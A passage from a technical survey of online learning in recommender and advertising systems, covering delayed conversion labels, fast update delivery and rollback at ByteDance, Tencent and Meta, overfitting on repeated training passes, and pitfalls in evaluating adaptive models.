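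The READER method has separate output branches for single and repeat purchases and uses three corrections. First, if a shopper has spent €20 so far, a calibrator estimates how much more they will spend and raises the training target to match. Second, the model trains again on the final value after seven days. Third, because the calibrator adds expected spending even when the shopper buys nothing more, a final step moves the model slightly away from that inflated target.

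| Model | AUC | Predictions within 20% of true value | Average error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.8035 | 24.9% | 0.822 |
| Daily updates on final values | 0.8055 | 25.6% | 0.813 |
| Online learning from values so far | 0.8165 | 25.0% | 0.808 |
| Two branches, online, no correction | 0.8161 | 25.6% | 0.851 |
| + calibrator | 0.8180 | 25.7% | 0.774 |
| + final values after seven days | 0.8235 | 26.0% | 0.753 |
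| + step away from inflated targets (READER) | 0.8235 | 26.1% | 0.752 |

Online learning ranked clicks better than daily updating, but fewer of its predictions were close to the true value. The comparison does not isolate the effect of frequent updates, because the daily model also waited seven days for every label, and Li and colleagues did not test a model that updated daily on partial values. Of the corrections, the calibrator reduced the average error most, while training on final values improved the ranking most.

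### Purchases net of refunds

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, predict whether a click leads to a purchase that the customer keeps. Delayed purchases bias the model's estimate of this net conversion rate downward, and delayed refunds bias it upward.

The CASCADE dataset contains 41.0 million clicks over 25 days, with 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. Luo and colleagues deliberately included more users with high refund rates, so these totals do not represent Taobao as a whole. In the main test, purchases counted if they came within three days of the click, and refunds counted if they came within three days of the purchase.

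| Model | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.7353 | 0.1810 |
| Daily updates on final outcomes | 0.7476 | 0.1805 |
| Online, re-entry with conversion formula | 0.7525 | 0.1801 |
| Online, DEFER | 0.7552 | 0.1777 |
| Online, TESLA | 0.7588 | 0.1767 |
| Final outcomes known immediately | 0.7643 | 0.1750 |

Every online method had a higher AUC than the daily model, which again had to wait for complete labels. The best method was TESLA, which Luo and colleagues developed themselves. It predicts purchases and refunds separately, then multiplies the purchase probability by the probability of no refund to get the net rate. In a preliminary test with a simpler method, predicting the net rate directly overestimated it by 24%, compared with 4% for separate predictions.

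The corrections for late refunds contributed little to TESLA's result. A 15-minute wait for early refunds raised the AUC from 0.7546 to 0.7553, and importance weights for refunds raised it to 0.7555. Letting the purchase and refund models share some of their parameters had a larger effect, raising the AUC to 0.7579. Finally, an extra loss that rewards ranking buyers above non-buyers and gives more weight to quick purchases raised it to 0.7588.

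Accuracy was highest with short waits. For purchases, it peaked at a wait of 0.05 days (72 minutes). For refunds, it was stable for waits of up to about 15 minutes and fell with longer ones. Neither benchmark paper reports a live test.

### TWICE: separate clocks for clicks and conversions

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a method that the Chinese video company Kuaishou introduced in its Kwai advertising system. It starts from the relation

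rate after one hour = rate after 30 days × share of conversions that arrive within one hour

An early conversion rate of 4% could mean that 10% of clickers buy and 40% of those buyers do so quickly, or that 5% buy and 80% do so quickly. Early labels alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so TWICE learns the delay from conversions as they arrive, whatever the age of the click, and the conversion rate from clicks that are one hour old.

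When traffic changes, newly arrived conversions give a biased estimate of how long conversions take. Suppose 10% of clickers buy, and half of those buyers purchase on the day of the click and half on the next day. If there were 1,000 clicks yesterday and 3,000 today, 150 of today's purchases come from today's clicks and 50 from yesterday's. Same-day purchases make up 75% of today's total, although only 50% of buyers purchase on the same day.

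TWICE corrects this by comparing arrivals with the number of buyers expected from each group of clicks. It adds up the conversion probabilities that the model predicted when the clicks occurred. In the example, these sums are 300 for today and 100 for yesterday. Since 150 is half of 300 and 50 is half of 100, the two delays are equally common. The full method divides the 30 days into 12 intervals. The probability that a newly arrived conversion has a delay in interval k is

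Q_k = (R_k·q_k/Δ_k) / Σ_j (R_j·q_j/Δ_j)

where R_k is the expected number of buyers among clicks of that age, q_k is the share of buyers whose delay falls in the interval, and Δ_k is the interval's length. Training adjusts the shares q so that the observed delays become as probable as possible.

The system uses new conversions to update only the delay model, and one-hour-old clicks to update only the conversion model, which predicts the 30-day conversion rate. To train the conversion model, the system multiplies its prediction by the estimated share of conversions that arrive within one hour, then compares the result with the label. The delay model uses ten coarse inputs, such as industry and device, because it needs many comparable clicks in each group.

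The method is exact only if the summed predictions are right and the delay pattern within each group is stable. A sale that makes people buy faster would violate the second condition. TWICE can adapt as the new conversions arrive, but a change in the delay pattern shows up slowly in conversions with long delays.

Li, Sha and colleagues tested TWICE on the Criteo data and on 174 million clicks from an industrial advertising dataset, of which 0.64% led to a conversion within 30 days:

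| Method | AUC, Criteo | AUC, industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected one-hour labels | 0.8353 | 0.9076 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.8366 | 0.9090 |
| ES-DFM | 0.8385 | 0.9130 |
| MISS, which combines several waiting times | 0.8395 | 0.9160 |
| TWICE | 0.8413 | 0.9185 |
| Final outcomes in place of one-hour labels | 0.8426 | 0.9226 |

TWICE closed 82% of the performance gap between models trained on uncorrected labels and those trained on final labels on Criteo, and 73% on the industrial data. Without the correction for changing traffic, its AUC fell to 0.8397 on Criteo and 0.9158 on the industrial data, about the same as MISS's. TWICE's advantage over MISS on Criteo was negligible for conversions within an hour (0.0001) and largest for those after 14 to 30 days (0.004). Because the waiting times and training procedures differed, these scores are not comparable with those from Gu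 and colleagues' test on Criteo, in which uncorrected labels reduced performance far more.

The live test ran for eight days on 10% of Kwai's traffic. The existing model used the same features and network and already corrected for late conversions with importance weights. After waiting 30 days for the final outcomes, Li, Sha and colleagues found that TWICE increased revenue by 1.86% and conversions by 2.06%. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. Preparing the data for each hourly update took 25 minutes instead of 20, while training still took 4 minutes and prediction time was unchanged. Kuaishou then deployed TWICE to all of Kwai's ad traffic.

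## Putting updates into service within minutes

An update improves predictions only once the new parameters reach the machines that answer users' requests. Copying the parameters of a small logistic regression takes a moment. A large recommender takes up terabytes, and its operator keeps copies in several data centres, so delivering an update can take longer than computing it.

### From a user action to a training example

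Suppose a viewer watches a cookery video to the end. When the service chose the video, it computed the model's inputs, such as the viewer's history and the video's topic. The record of the viewing arrives later and separately, so a program called a joiner must match it to those inputs to form a labelled example.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that does this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Inputs and actions travel through two separate queues, and each request has a unique key, so the joiner can pair them in whatever order they arrive. Some users take days to buy, so inputs that wait a long time for an action are moved from memory to disk. Training machines read the finished examples from another queue and update the parameters immediately.

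Monolith trains on only a sample of the negative examples and corrects for this when it makes predictions. If it keeps one negative in ten, the learned odds of a positive outcome are ten times too high, so it subtracts ln 10, or about 2.3, from every log-odds score.

The joiner must also use the inputs as they were when the prediction was made. If it looked up a listener's history an hour later, it would include tracks played since, and perhaps the outcome the model should learn to predict. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes how Yandex Music, a streaming service, handles this. The serving system records when each history ended, and later rebuilds the history up to that moment with the same code. It also removes bots, fraud and traffic from experimental models.

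Yandex Music puts new parameters into service every 10 minutes, but the median delay between a listener's action and a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes, and 1% of actions take more than an hour. The system waits at least 15 minutes to group a listener's actions into a session, and processing, queueing, training and uploading add to the delay. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) gives similar figures for another recommender, with updates every ten minutes and training data that are typically less than an hour old. In a live test, the new Yandex model raised the number of active users by 4.53%, but it replaced a whole chain of older models, so the contribution of fast updates is unknown.

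### Sending only what has changed

Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that training has changed since the last transfer and sends only those to the serving machines, about once a minute. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. Monolith's models usually take up several terabytes, so sending a complete copy would strain the network, and each serving machine would need room for both the old and the new version.

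The dense layers, which combine the embeddings into a prediction, are updated in service only once a day, when traffic is lowest. The embeddings of the viewer and the cookery video can change within minutes, while the layers that use them may be a day old. Liu and colleagues noticed no loss from this mismatch. They argue that dense layers change much more slowly than embeddings.

Other operators make a similar division. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a model that trains in full every day and updates only its embedding tables in between, with the dense parameters of one component frozen to keep its output stable. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that dense parameters can be tens of minutes old without harming performance, but item embeddings in the final ranking stage benefit from immediate updates.

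Monolith also gives each user and item its own embedding, so new ads don't inherit the embeddings of retired ones. To save memory, it creates an embedding only after an item has appeared a set number of times, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. A new video therefore briefly lacks its own embedding.

ByteDance backs up the parameters on its training machines only once a day. Liu and colleagues justify this with an example in which 1,000 machines share a model and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One machine then fails every ten days on average, and if the service has 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day of updates for 15,000 of them.

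### Monolith's two tests

To measure the value of frequent updates, Liu and colleagues trained a click model on five days of public Criteo data and replayed the next two days in order. The model predicted each slice of data before learning from it. They compared its AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100, with that of a copy that stopped learning after the first five days.

| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC of fixed model |
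|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updates every five hours produced about two-thirds of the gain from updates every 30 minutes. Going from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. Since 30 minutes was the shortest interval tested, the results do not directly support updating every minute.

The live test produced a far larger effect than the replay, where the best improvement was about 0.5%. On one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1% on each of seven days, compared with batch training. Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch-trained model was or how often it was retrained. If it had gone weeks without an update, daily retraining might have achieved much of the same gain. The result is evidence against leaving that model without updates, but it does not show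 how much updates within minutes add to a good retraining schedule.

### What a 20-minute delay costs

Sima, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Ekko*, report a cleaner live test at Tencent. They made two copies of the ranking model in a short-video service and gave each 1% of the traffic, for both training and serving. One copy learned from new data immediately. The other received the same kind of data 20 minutes late. After 15 days, the copy with fresher data had the following results relative to the delayed one:

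| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Share of recommended videos less than an hour old | +3.82% |
| Total time spent browsing videos | +1.68% |
| Share of users who clicked on comments | +2.17% |
| Share of users who swiped through the video list | −1.30% |

Because the delay was the only intended difference, the test gives a direct estimate of the effect of a 20-minute delay. That effect appears to be considerable in a service where people constantly upload new videos. However, Sima and colleagues give no margins of error, and a model that learns from all the traffic might gain a different amount from faster updates. The test also doesn't show whether a delay of one minute would be noticeably worse than one of a few seconds.

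Ekko, the system behind the test, delivers updates in seconds. Serving machines regularly check one another for changed groups of parameters and fetch only the new values. If a parameter has changed five times since the last check, they fetch only its latest value. For each group of parameters, one machine per data centre fetches the changes over the slow long-distance links, and the others copy from it.

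In a trial with ten simulated data centres, Ekko delivered model updates in 2.6 seconds, while sending a complete 113-gigabyte model to each centre would have taken more than 29 minutes. In production, Ekko updates models totalling 40 terabytes across six data centres in 2.4 seconds and uses 3% of the network traffic. These times cover only the delivery of parameters, so the delay from a user's action to a changed prediction is longer.

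When the network is congested, Ekko sends the most useful updates first. It ranks them by

priority = (relative size of the gradient + newness of the parameter) × the model's share of requests

Sima and colleagues tested the ranking by cutting the bandwidth for updates by 92%. Without the ranking, the recommendations included 2.32% fewer videos less than an hour old.

*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model that makes an early selection of videos for Instagram Reels. To save time, the model stores each video's embedding instead of computing it for every request. Meta's new system delivers a new embedding in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes with the old one. In a live comparison, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and views of those less than an hour old rose by 6–7%.

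Faster delivery was one of five changes. The new system also had 50% more room for embeddings and could score videos that had none. Previously, only 10–20% of videos from the last 15 minutes had a stored embedding, and the rest got a fixed low score. The gain for the newest videos may therefore come mainly from no longer giving most of them that fixed score. In an early prototype, faster delivery alone led users to reshare videos more often, but Na and colleagues do not say how much more.

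The old system also had a fault that caused a complete new copy of the model to overwrite recently delivered embeddings every hour with ones computed from hours-old data. The recommendations then contained fewer recent videos until the faster updates caught up.

These results, like LinkedIn's live results in a later section, come from services where new items appear constantly, so they provide little evidence about products that change slowly.

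### Checking updates and undoing them

Operators traditionally save a complete copy of the updated model, test it, and send it out only if it passes. According to Sima and colleagues, saving and testing a model of several terabytes can take tens of minutes. Ekko is faster because it skips this check. The risk is that an update based on a few seconds of data reflects an unusual group of users, or a fault in the logs, and makes predictions worse.

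Ekko therefore checks for harmful updates after they have gone live. A baseline model, which learns from the same stream with a delay of several minutes, usually serves less than 1% of users. If users of the main model start to respond less well than users of the baseline, the system can treat a recent update as harmful.

How quickly this detects a bad update depends on traffic. Suppose the click rate is 5% under the baseline, and a bad update lowers it to 4.5% under the main model. For the difference to be three times the standard error, the baseline needs about 17,100 impressions. If the baseline gets 1% of the traffic, this takes under two minutes on a service with a million impressions a minute, but nearly three hours on one with 10,000. By then the baseline may have learned from the same bad data, and the difference may have disappeared.

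When Ekko detects damage, it sends requests to a healthy model and stops training the faulty one. Separate machines called witness servers hold a healthy copy of the parameters and a log of recent changes. They find the parameters that differ from the healthy copy and restore only those. Restoring the state from one minute earlier took 6.4 seconds, while reloading the whole model took 1,157 seconds (about 19 minutes). Neither figure includes the time to detect the problem or to bring the copies of the model to the same values.

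Meta lets its engineers choose how much checking to do:

| Check before release | Release |
|---|---|
| Tens of minutes of tests | 10% of machines first, the rest after 15 minutes |
| A few minutes of light tests | All at once, or in two stages one minute apart |
| Basic error checks only | Immediate, with fast detection and rollback |

Complete new versions of a model go through the slowest procedure because their structure may have changed. For partial updates, some teams run the light tests and others release immediately. Meta notes that immediate release makes sense only if failures are rare and the benefit of a fresher model outweighs the harm they cause.

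A rough calculation shows that faster rollback makes it worthwhile to skip checks even when failures are more frequent. Suppose again that a service earns €100,000 a day, and that skipping a 20-minute check raises revenue by 1%, or €1,000 a day. Suppose also that a bad update halves revenue until someone undoes it, which costs about €35 a minute. If detection takes ten minutes, each failure costs about €350 with Ekko's rollback and about €1,020 with a full reload. Skipping the check is then worthwhile with up to nearly three failures a day using Ekko's rollback, but only about one using a full reload.

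### When too much of the model changes

Sending only the changed parameters saves little bandwidth if most parameters change. In an average hour, 3.08% of the parameters in Tencent's models change, and even in an especially active model, only 4.3% change in ten minutes. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that training changed 58% of a large Meta model in ten minutes. Sending all of these changes every ten minutes would take much more bandwidth than sending the complete model once an hour.

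This model also performed worse when updates were delayed. After seven hours without an update, its normalised entropy was more than 0.6% worse than that of a fully up-to-date copy. Meta considered any worsening above 0.01% unacceptable.

QuickUpdate therefore sends only the 5% of embedding rows that matter most, along with all the dense layers, every ten minutes. The training algorithm already keeps a record of each row's past gradients to set its learning rates, and QuickUpdate picks the rows whose record has changed most since the last update. In a test, updating the top 10% of rows chosen this way recovered all of the accuracy gain from a complete update. Choosing rows by the total size of the record recovered only 70%, perhaps because a popular old item can have a large total even if it has hardly changed recently.

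Small differences build up in the rows that QuickUpdate leaves out, so it sends the complete model every six hours. With this schedule, the loss relative to a fully fresh model stayed below 0.01% on average. Each hour, it sends data equal to 43.6% of the model's size, compared with 600% for sending a complete copy every ten minutes.

The complete copy leaves out embeddings that training has hardly changed, and the partial updates cannot add them back. If a user returns after a long absence, their fresh embedding may not enter service for up to six hours. This delay barely affects average accuracy, but it affects the users whose behaviour the model has the least information about. Matam and colleagues measured accuracy on recorded data, so their results do not show how users would have responded.

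Partial updates were one step in a longer effort to shorten delays at Meta:

| Period | Method | Time to deliver an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Complete copies | 3–6 hours |
| 2021–2022 | Smaller copies, shared between machines | 1–2 hours for some models |
| 2022–2023 | Partial updates | 10–30 minutes |
| Since 2024 | Each part sent as soon as it changes | About 1 minute |

Meta says that fresher models significantly improve engagement, but gives no figures for any of these steps.

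### Mixing old and new parameters

While an update is loading, a serving machine can hold a mix of new and old parameters. Operators used to prevent this by loading the new model on spare machines and redirecting traffic to them. QuickUpdate changes the parameters in place while the machine continues to answer requests. Matam and colleagues found that the mix was more accurate than the old model. Loading 30% of the new parameters gave 54% of the eventual accuracy gain, and loading 70% gave about 94%.

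Not every kind of model can safely be updated partway through a request. Some newer recommenders generate a short code for an item, one symbol at a time, instead of scoring a list of candidates. If an update changes what the symbols mean, a code started under the old version and finished under the new one may point to the wrong item.

*RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou updates parameters without mixing old and new versions within a request. The system loads and checks the new version alongside the old one, briefly holds back new requests while those in progress finish on the old version, and then switches. Kuaishou's cluster performs up to 107 such updates a minute, so keeping versions separate does not rule out frequent updates.

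### Training on the serving machines

All these systems train in one place and send the results to another. For the largest models, even partial updates can take too long. Sending 10% of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 26 minutes.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, propose LiveUpdate, a system that trains on the serving machines themselves, using their idle processors. At ByteDance, the serving machines' main processors reach a peak load of only about 20%, because graphics chips handle much of the computation.

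Training the full embedding tables on these machines would take too much memory, so LiveUpdate leaves them unchanged and learns a small correction. For item i, the model uses

new embedding = W_i + A_i · B

Here W_i is the stored embedding, A_i is a short list of numbers for that item, and B is a small matrix that all items in the table share. If an embedding has 16 numbers and A_i has three, B has three rows of 16 numbers. Each row is a direction in which embeddings can move, and A_i sets how far item i's embedding moves in each. Three directions captured 80% of the variation in the gradients in one table of Criteo data, and six captured 80% in another. LiveUpdate adjusts the number of directions as it trains and keeps corrections only for frequently updated items. The corrections take up about 2% as much memory as the full tables.

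Each serving machine trains on a buffer of the last ten minutes of requests and outcomes. The machines regularly exchange their corrections. If several have changed the correction for the same item, they all adopt the version from the highest-numbered machine, and what the others learned about that item is lost. Once an hour, a complete update from the central training system stops errors from accumulating.

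Yu and colleagues compared the methods over one hour, with updates every ten minutes. The table shows the percentage difference in AUC from a system that sends every changed parameter:

| Method | Avazu (ad clicks) | Criteo (ad clicks) | ByteDance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| QuickUpdate, top 5% of changes | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| QuickUpdate, top 10% of changes | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
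| LiveUpdate | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

The advantage ranged from 0.04% to 0.24% across all versions of LiveUpdate, including those with a fixed number of directions. Surprisingly, a restricted correction beat an update of every changed parameter. Perhaps the restriction filters out some of the noise in recent data, but Yu and colleagues do not test this.

With updates every five minutes, LiveUpdate spent three to five minutes of each hour on training. At best, it needed half the time QuickUpdate took to transfer its parameters. Training on the same machines that served requests at first more than doubled the longest response times. Yu and colleagues removed almost all of this slowdown by reserving separate processor cores for training and reusing embeddings already in memory.

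These results come from replaying data on an eight-machine test cluster, not from a live test. Yu and colleagues suggest that the higher AUC could raise revenue by 1.60–4.11%, but they base this on earlier studies at ByteDance and Tencent, not on a test of LiveUpdate. The ten-minute buffer also limits what LiveUpdate can learn between the hourly updates, because it is long enough to capture most clicks but would miss many purchases.

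## Overfitting to recent data and how to test for it

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new cases. Frequent updating can cause this in two ways. A small recent batch may contain too few outcomes to distinguish a real change from chance, so an update can fit noise. If training reuses examples, the model can also partly memorise their outcomes.

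### Noise in small updates

Suppose an ad with a true click rate of 5% gets 20 impressions between two updates. There is a 36% chance that nobody clicks and an 8% chance of three or more clicks. A model that fitted this batch exactly would put the click rate at zero in the first case and at 15% or more in the second, although the true rate had not changed. A lower learning rate reduces these errors but slows the response to real changes, as the earlier calculation of lag and noise showed.

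Larger batches help less than expected because most IDs are rare. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a sample of 10 million impressions from Alibaba's advertising system. The average advertised item appeared in only 11 of them, and the rarer half of IDs made up 2.5% of occurrences.

Dropout, a common precaution against overfitting, randomly omits some inputs during training. McMahan and colleagues tried it at Google with rates from 10% to 50%. Dropout never improved accuracy and usually reduced it. They suspect that when inputs are sparse and labels are noisy, dropout just gives the model less data to learn from.

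### Why a second pass can do harm

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of click models with embeddings, accuracy on the next day's data rose throughout the first pass over the training data and fell sharply as soon as the second began. The same happened on public data from Amazon and Taobao. Image classifiers, by contrast, often train on the same data hundreds of times and overfit gradually.

Zhang and colleagues then varied one part of the system at a time. Logistic regression overfitted only slightly. A neural network still showed the sudden drop when each embedding was a single number, which gave it about as many parameters as the logistic regression. The model's structure, in which dense layers combine learned embeddings, therefore seems to matter more than its size. Batch size, dropout and weight decay (which shrinks all parameters a little at each step) made no clear difference. Optimisers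 that train the model quickly, such as Adam, made the drop more likely. Removing the IDs of the advertised item and of previously clicked items prevented it, but the resulting model was less accurate than one that kept all the inputs and trained on each example only once. They suggest that this is why most industrial click models make only one pass through the data.

In *Beyond One Epoch*, a study from Meta, Lettich and Gupta (2026) offer an explanation for why models overfit on a second pass through the same data. In the first pass, the model predicts each outcome before learning from it. By the second pass, that outcome has already changed the embeddings used to predict it. The dense layers learn to rely on this information about the outcome, which the embeddings don't contain for new examples.

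A simple version of their argument uses film ratings, measured as differences from the overall average. Suppose a film's embedding is the average of its N ratings in the training data, and the dense layers multiply it by a weight w. Films' true averages have a variance of 1, and individual ratings vary around them with a variance of 4. For a new rating, the best weight is

w = 1 / (1 + 4/N)

For predicting new ratings, the best weight on a film's average is 0.33 if the film has two ratings and 0.96 if it has 100. For the ratings that went into the average, the best weight is always 1. Using a weight of 1 on new ratings adds error mostly for rarely rated films. It raises the squared error from 4.67 to 6.00 for the film with two ratings, and by less than 0.002 for the film with 100.

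Lettich and Gupta reproduced the fault within a single pass. For each batch, they updated the embeddings, recomputed the predictions, and then updated the dense layers, so each outcome could influence its own prediction. Log loss on new data rose by between 1.9% and 13.1% across three datasets. When they updated the dense layers first, log loss changed by less than 0.5%. This kind of leak is therefore enough to cause overfitting, though Lettich and Gupta have not measured how much of the second-pass drop it explains.

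Zhang and colleagues reduced the drop by freezing the dense layers after the first pass, while Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction*, found that the embeddings were the part to control. These findings may be compatible. If the embeddings store the trace and the dense layers use it, interfering with either could reduce the drop.

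### Training more than once without the drop

Fan and colleagues at Kuaishou reset the embeddings to random values before each pass and keep the dense layers. On public Taobao data, two such passes gave a basic network an AUC of 0.9034, compared with 0.8714 after one ordinary pass. A reset would erase what a continuously trained model has learned from earlier data, so for such models they keep several sets of embeddings and train each set once on every new block of data. In a nine-day A/B test, this raised revenue by 0.32%. The extra sets take up storage, which is a serious drawback when embeddings make up most of the model.

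Two newer systems, *EST* (2026) and *LazFormer* (2026), reset the embeddings to an earlier trained state instead of to random values. In *EST*, this raised AUC computed within groups by 0.44%.

In *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, Li and Lyu (2025) attribute overfitting to the unchecked growth of embeddings. Their method, AdamAR, shrinks an embedding in proportion to the number of updates since it last changed. With a base rate of 0.001, an item that returns after 200 updates has its embedding shrunk by 20%, and one that returns after 1,000 has its embedding reset to zero. This limits overfitting but may also discard useful knowledge about a user who has been away.

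Lettich and Gupta leave the embeddings alone and penalise the dense layers for relying heavily on rarely trained ones. They compared their method with the others on three public datasets:

| Training | AUC, Amazon | AUC, MovieLens | AUC, Avazu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.8523 | 0.6766 | 0.7405 |
| Four passes, no remedy | 0.8233 | 0.5097 | 0.6837 |
| Four passes, embeddings reset | 0.8649 | 0.6707 | 0.7413 |
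| Four passes, AdamAR | 0.8656 | 0.6752 | 0.7501 |
| Four passes, Lettich and Gupta's penalty | 0.8754 | 0.6824 | 0.7547 |

On Avazu, AdamAR had already reached an AUC of 0.7489 after one pass, so most of its gain there came from better single-pass training. On Amazon, a second pass without any remedy raised the AUC to 0.8594, and the AUC fell only in the third pass.

Overfitting can be mild in production. Qiu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training*, trained a Pinterest ad model twice on 110 days of data. Its loss on new data rose by 0.13% at the start of the second pass but finished 1.38% below its level after the first. The initial rise was larger for rare outcomes, at 1.19% for items added to a shopping cart after a click. Slowing learning for rare IDs helped at first, but a model without this remedy caught up after eight more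 days of training on fresh data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that remedies may be unnecessary when fresh data keep arriving, except perhaps in online learning with several passes, where a model may go into service before new data can correct it.

A standard online learner uses each example once, so it avoids the overfitting that a second pass can cause. But the methods for delayed feedback train on some clicks twice, and DEFER trains on all of them twice. These methods still improved accuracy in tests, so the benefit of corrected labels evidently outweighed any harm from repetition.

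### Progressive validation

Progressive validation is a reliable way to measure an online learner's accuracy. It uses a similar rule, that the model must predict an outcome before learning from it. The system predicts each new example's outcome with its current parameters and stores the prediction. Once the outcome is available, the system computes the loss from the stored prediction before updating the model. The running score is the average loss over the last hour or day.

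Scoring a model on an example after updating on it would reward memorising, and even a single example shows the difference. In the earlier logistic regression example, the model predicted a 4.7% chance of a click, and the user clicked, giving a log loss of 3.05. After the update, the model would have predicted 5.7% for the same impression, giving a log loss of 2.87.

Progressive validation tests the model on outcomes it has not yet learned from, much as live service does. It uses every example for both training and testing, so it can detect smaller differences than a test on a small held-out sample. It takes little extra computation, because the system has to compute each prediction anyway to find the gradient. Google computes the scores hourly and breaks them down by country, query topic and page layout, because performance can fall in one country even when it improves slightly overall.

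Log loss is lower when clicks are rare, regardless of the model, so an unchanged model can appear to improve if the click rate falls overnight. McMahan and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline on the same data and report the percentage difference.

A test on stored data can overrate a model when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a shopper clicks on Monday and buys on Thursday. If the test supplies the purchase immediately after the click, the model can use it for Tuesday's predictions, which would be impossible in live service. The test must therefore supply each outcome at the time it originally arrived. In Gu and colleagues' test on Criteo's data, immediate access to final outcomes gave a higher AUC than any method that could work in live service. Slow outcomes also mean that even a correct score is out of date. With a 30-day attribution window, the latest complete score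 describes the model as it was a month ago.

Tuning on the whole stream also biases the test. If an engineer tries 20 learning rates and reports the one with the lowest loss, the same data has been used both to choose the rate and to score it. If all 20 are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the best will typically look about 0.19% better than average. The engineer should choose settings on an early part of the stream and report results only for the rest. *AIBL* (2026) does this with 45,312 records of electricity prices, using the first 5,000 to prepare the model, the next 5,000 to choose its settings, and the remaining 35,312 to score it.

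### Choosing settings while the data drift

Engineers usually test new settings by training candidate models on stored data in chronological order. For large advertising models, each run can involve hundreds of billions of examples, so stopping poor candidates early would save a lot of computation. Drift makes poor candidates hard to identify early because each candidate's loss rises and falls as the data changes. On Criteo 1TB, a dataset covering 24 days of ads, these swings in loss were much larger than the differences between candidates.

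*Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, a Google study published in December 2025, found that all candidates' losses rose and fell together. Subtracting a reference model's loss removes most of this shared movement and makes the differences between candidates visible. The study uses this in a two-stage search. The first stage trains the candidates only partially, which is enough to identify the best ones, and the second trains those in full.

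At set points in the first stage, the search ranks the remaining candidates by predicted final loss and drops the worst. If it drops half of those remaining after 25%, 50% and 75% of the stream, it uses 47% of the compute needed to train every candidate to the end. Training on only half of the non-clicks reduces this to about 24% when clicks are rare.

The study compares three ways to predict a candidate's final loss:

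- The simplest assumes that its current performance will continue.
- The second extends the learning curve with the formula E + A/D^α, where D is the share of the stream used so far. It fits E, A and α to the differences between candidates.
- The third makes separate predictions for groups of similar examples and weights them by how common each group is in the final days. A candidate that is good at a growing type of traffic therefore gets credit for it. This is possible because the data are already stored.

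The researchers considered the search successful if the three candidates it chose had an average loss within 0.1% of the average for the true best three, which is about how much different random starting values can change a model's loss. On Criteo 1TB, the most advanced version, which made separate predictions for each group, met this target with as little as one-tenth of the computation of a full search. In an industrial advertising system with about 100 times as much data, the researchers tested only the simplest form of prediction, which halved the computation.

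These savings apply to finding the settings that work best in the final three days of the stored stream. The study does not test how long those settings remain the best. An operator would also need data from after those three days to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen settings' accuracy.

### High scores without learning

Even when a model is tested in chronological order, a high score may be weak evidence of adaptation. If each outcome matches the previous one 85% of the time, predicting "same as before" is 85% accurate without using any input features.

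This is the case in the Electricity benchmark, the set of price records used in *AIBL*. The task is to predict every half hour whether the price in New South Wales will go up or down. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 experiments that had used it. "Down" is the answer 58% of the time. If outcomes were independent, repeating the last one would be right 51% of the time, but it is right 85% of the time because a rise or fall typically lasts several hours.

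Žliobaitė then considered a drift detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the model forgets everything and predicts whichever outcome has been more common since. Without alarms, the model is 58% accurate. Its accuracy rises with the number of alarms and reaches 85% when an alarm follows every example. Frequent forgetting thus looks like successful drift detection, although the alarms have nothing to do with drift.

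Only two of the ten adaptive methods that Žliobaitė ran on this benchmark beat the last outcome:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging, the best adaptive method | 88.6% |
| Same as the last outcome | 85.3% |
| Group of models with ADWIN | 84.5% |
| Single model with the Drift Detection Method | 82.7% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple classifier without drift detection | 74.2% |
| Always "down" | 57.5% |

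The Drift Detection Method appears to have improved accuracy by more than 8 percentage points over naive Bayes alone. Comparing it with a baseline that always predicts the last outcome will repeat puts this gain in doubt.

The benchmark is still in use. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate that settles at about 14.6% and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain why the error shows no sudden jumps. Predicting that each outcome will match the previous one gives an error rate of 14.7%.

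Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found the same problem in two large streams of photographs. In one, the model must identify 10,788 landmarks, and in the other it must work out where each photograph was taken. Repeating the previous label, without using the image, was right 50% of the time on the landmarks. Choosing the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time on the locations. These methods probably work because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

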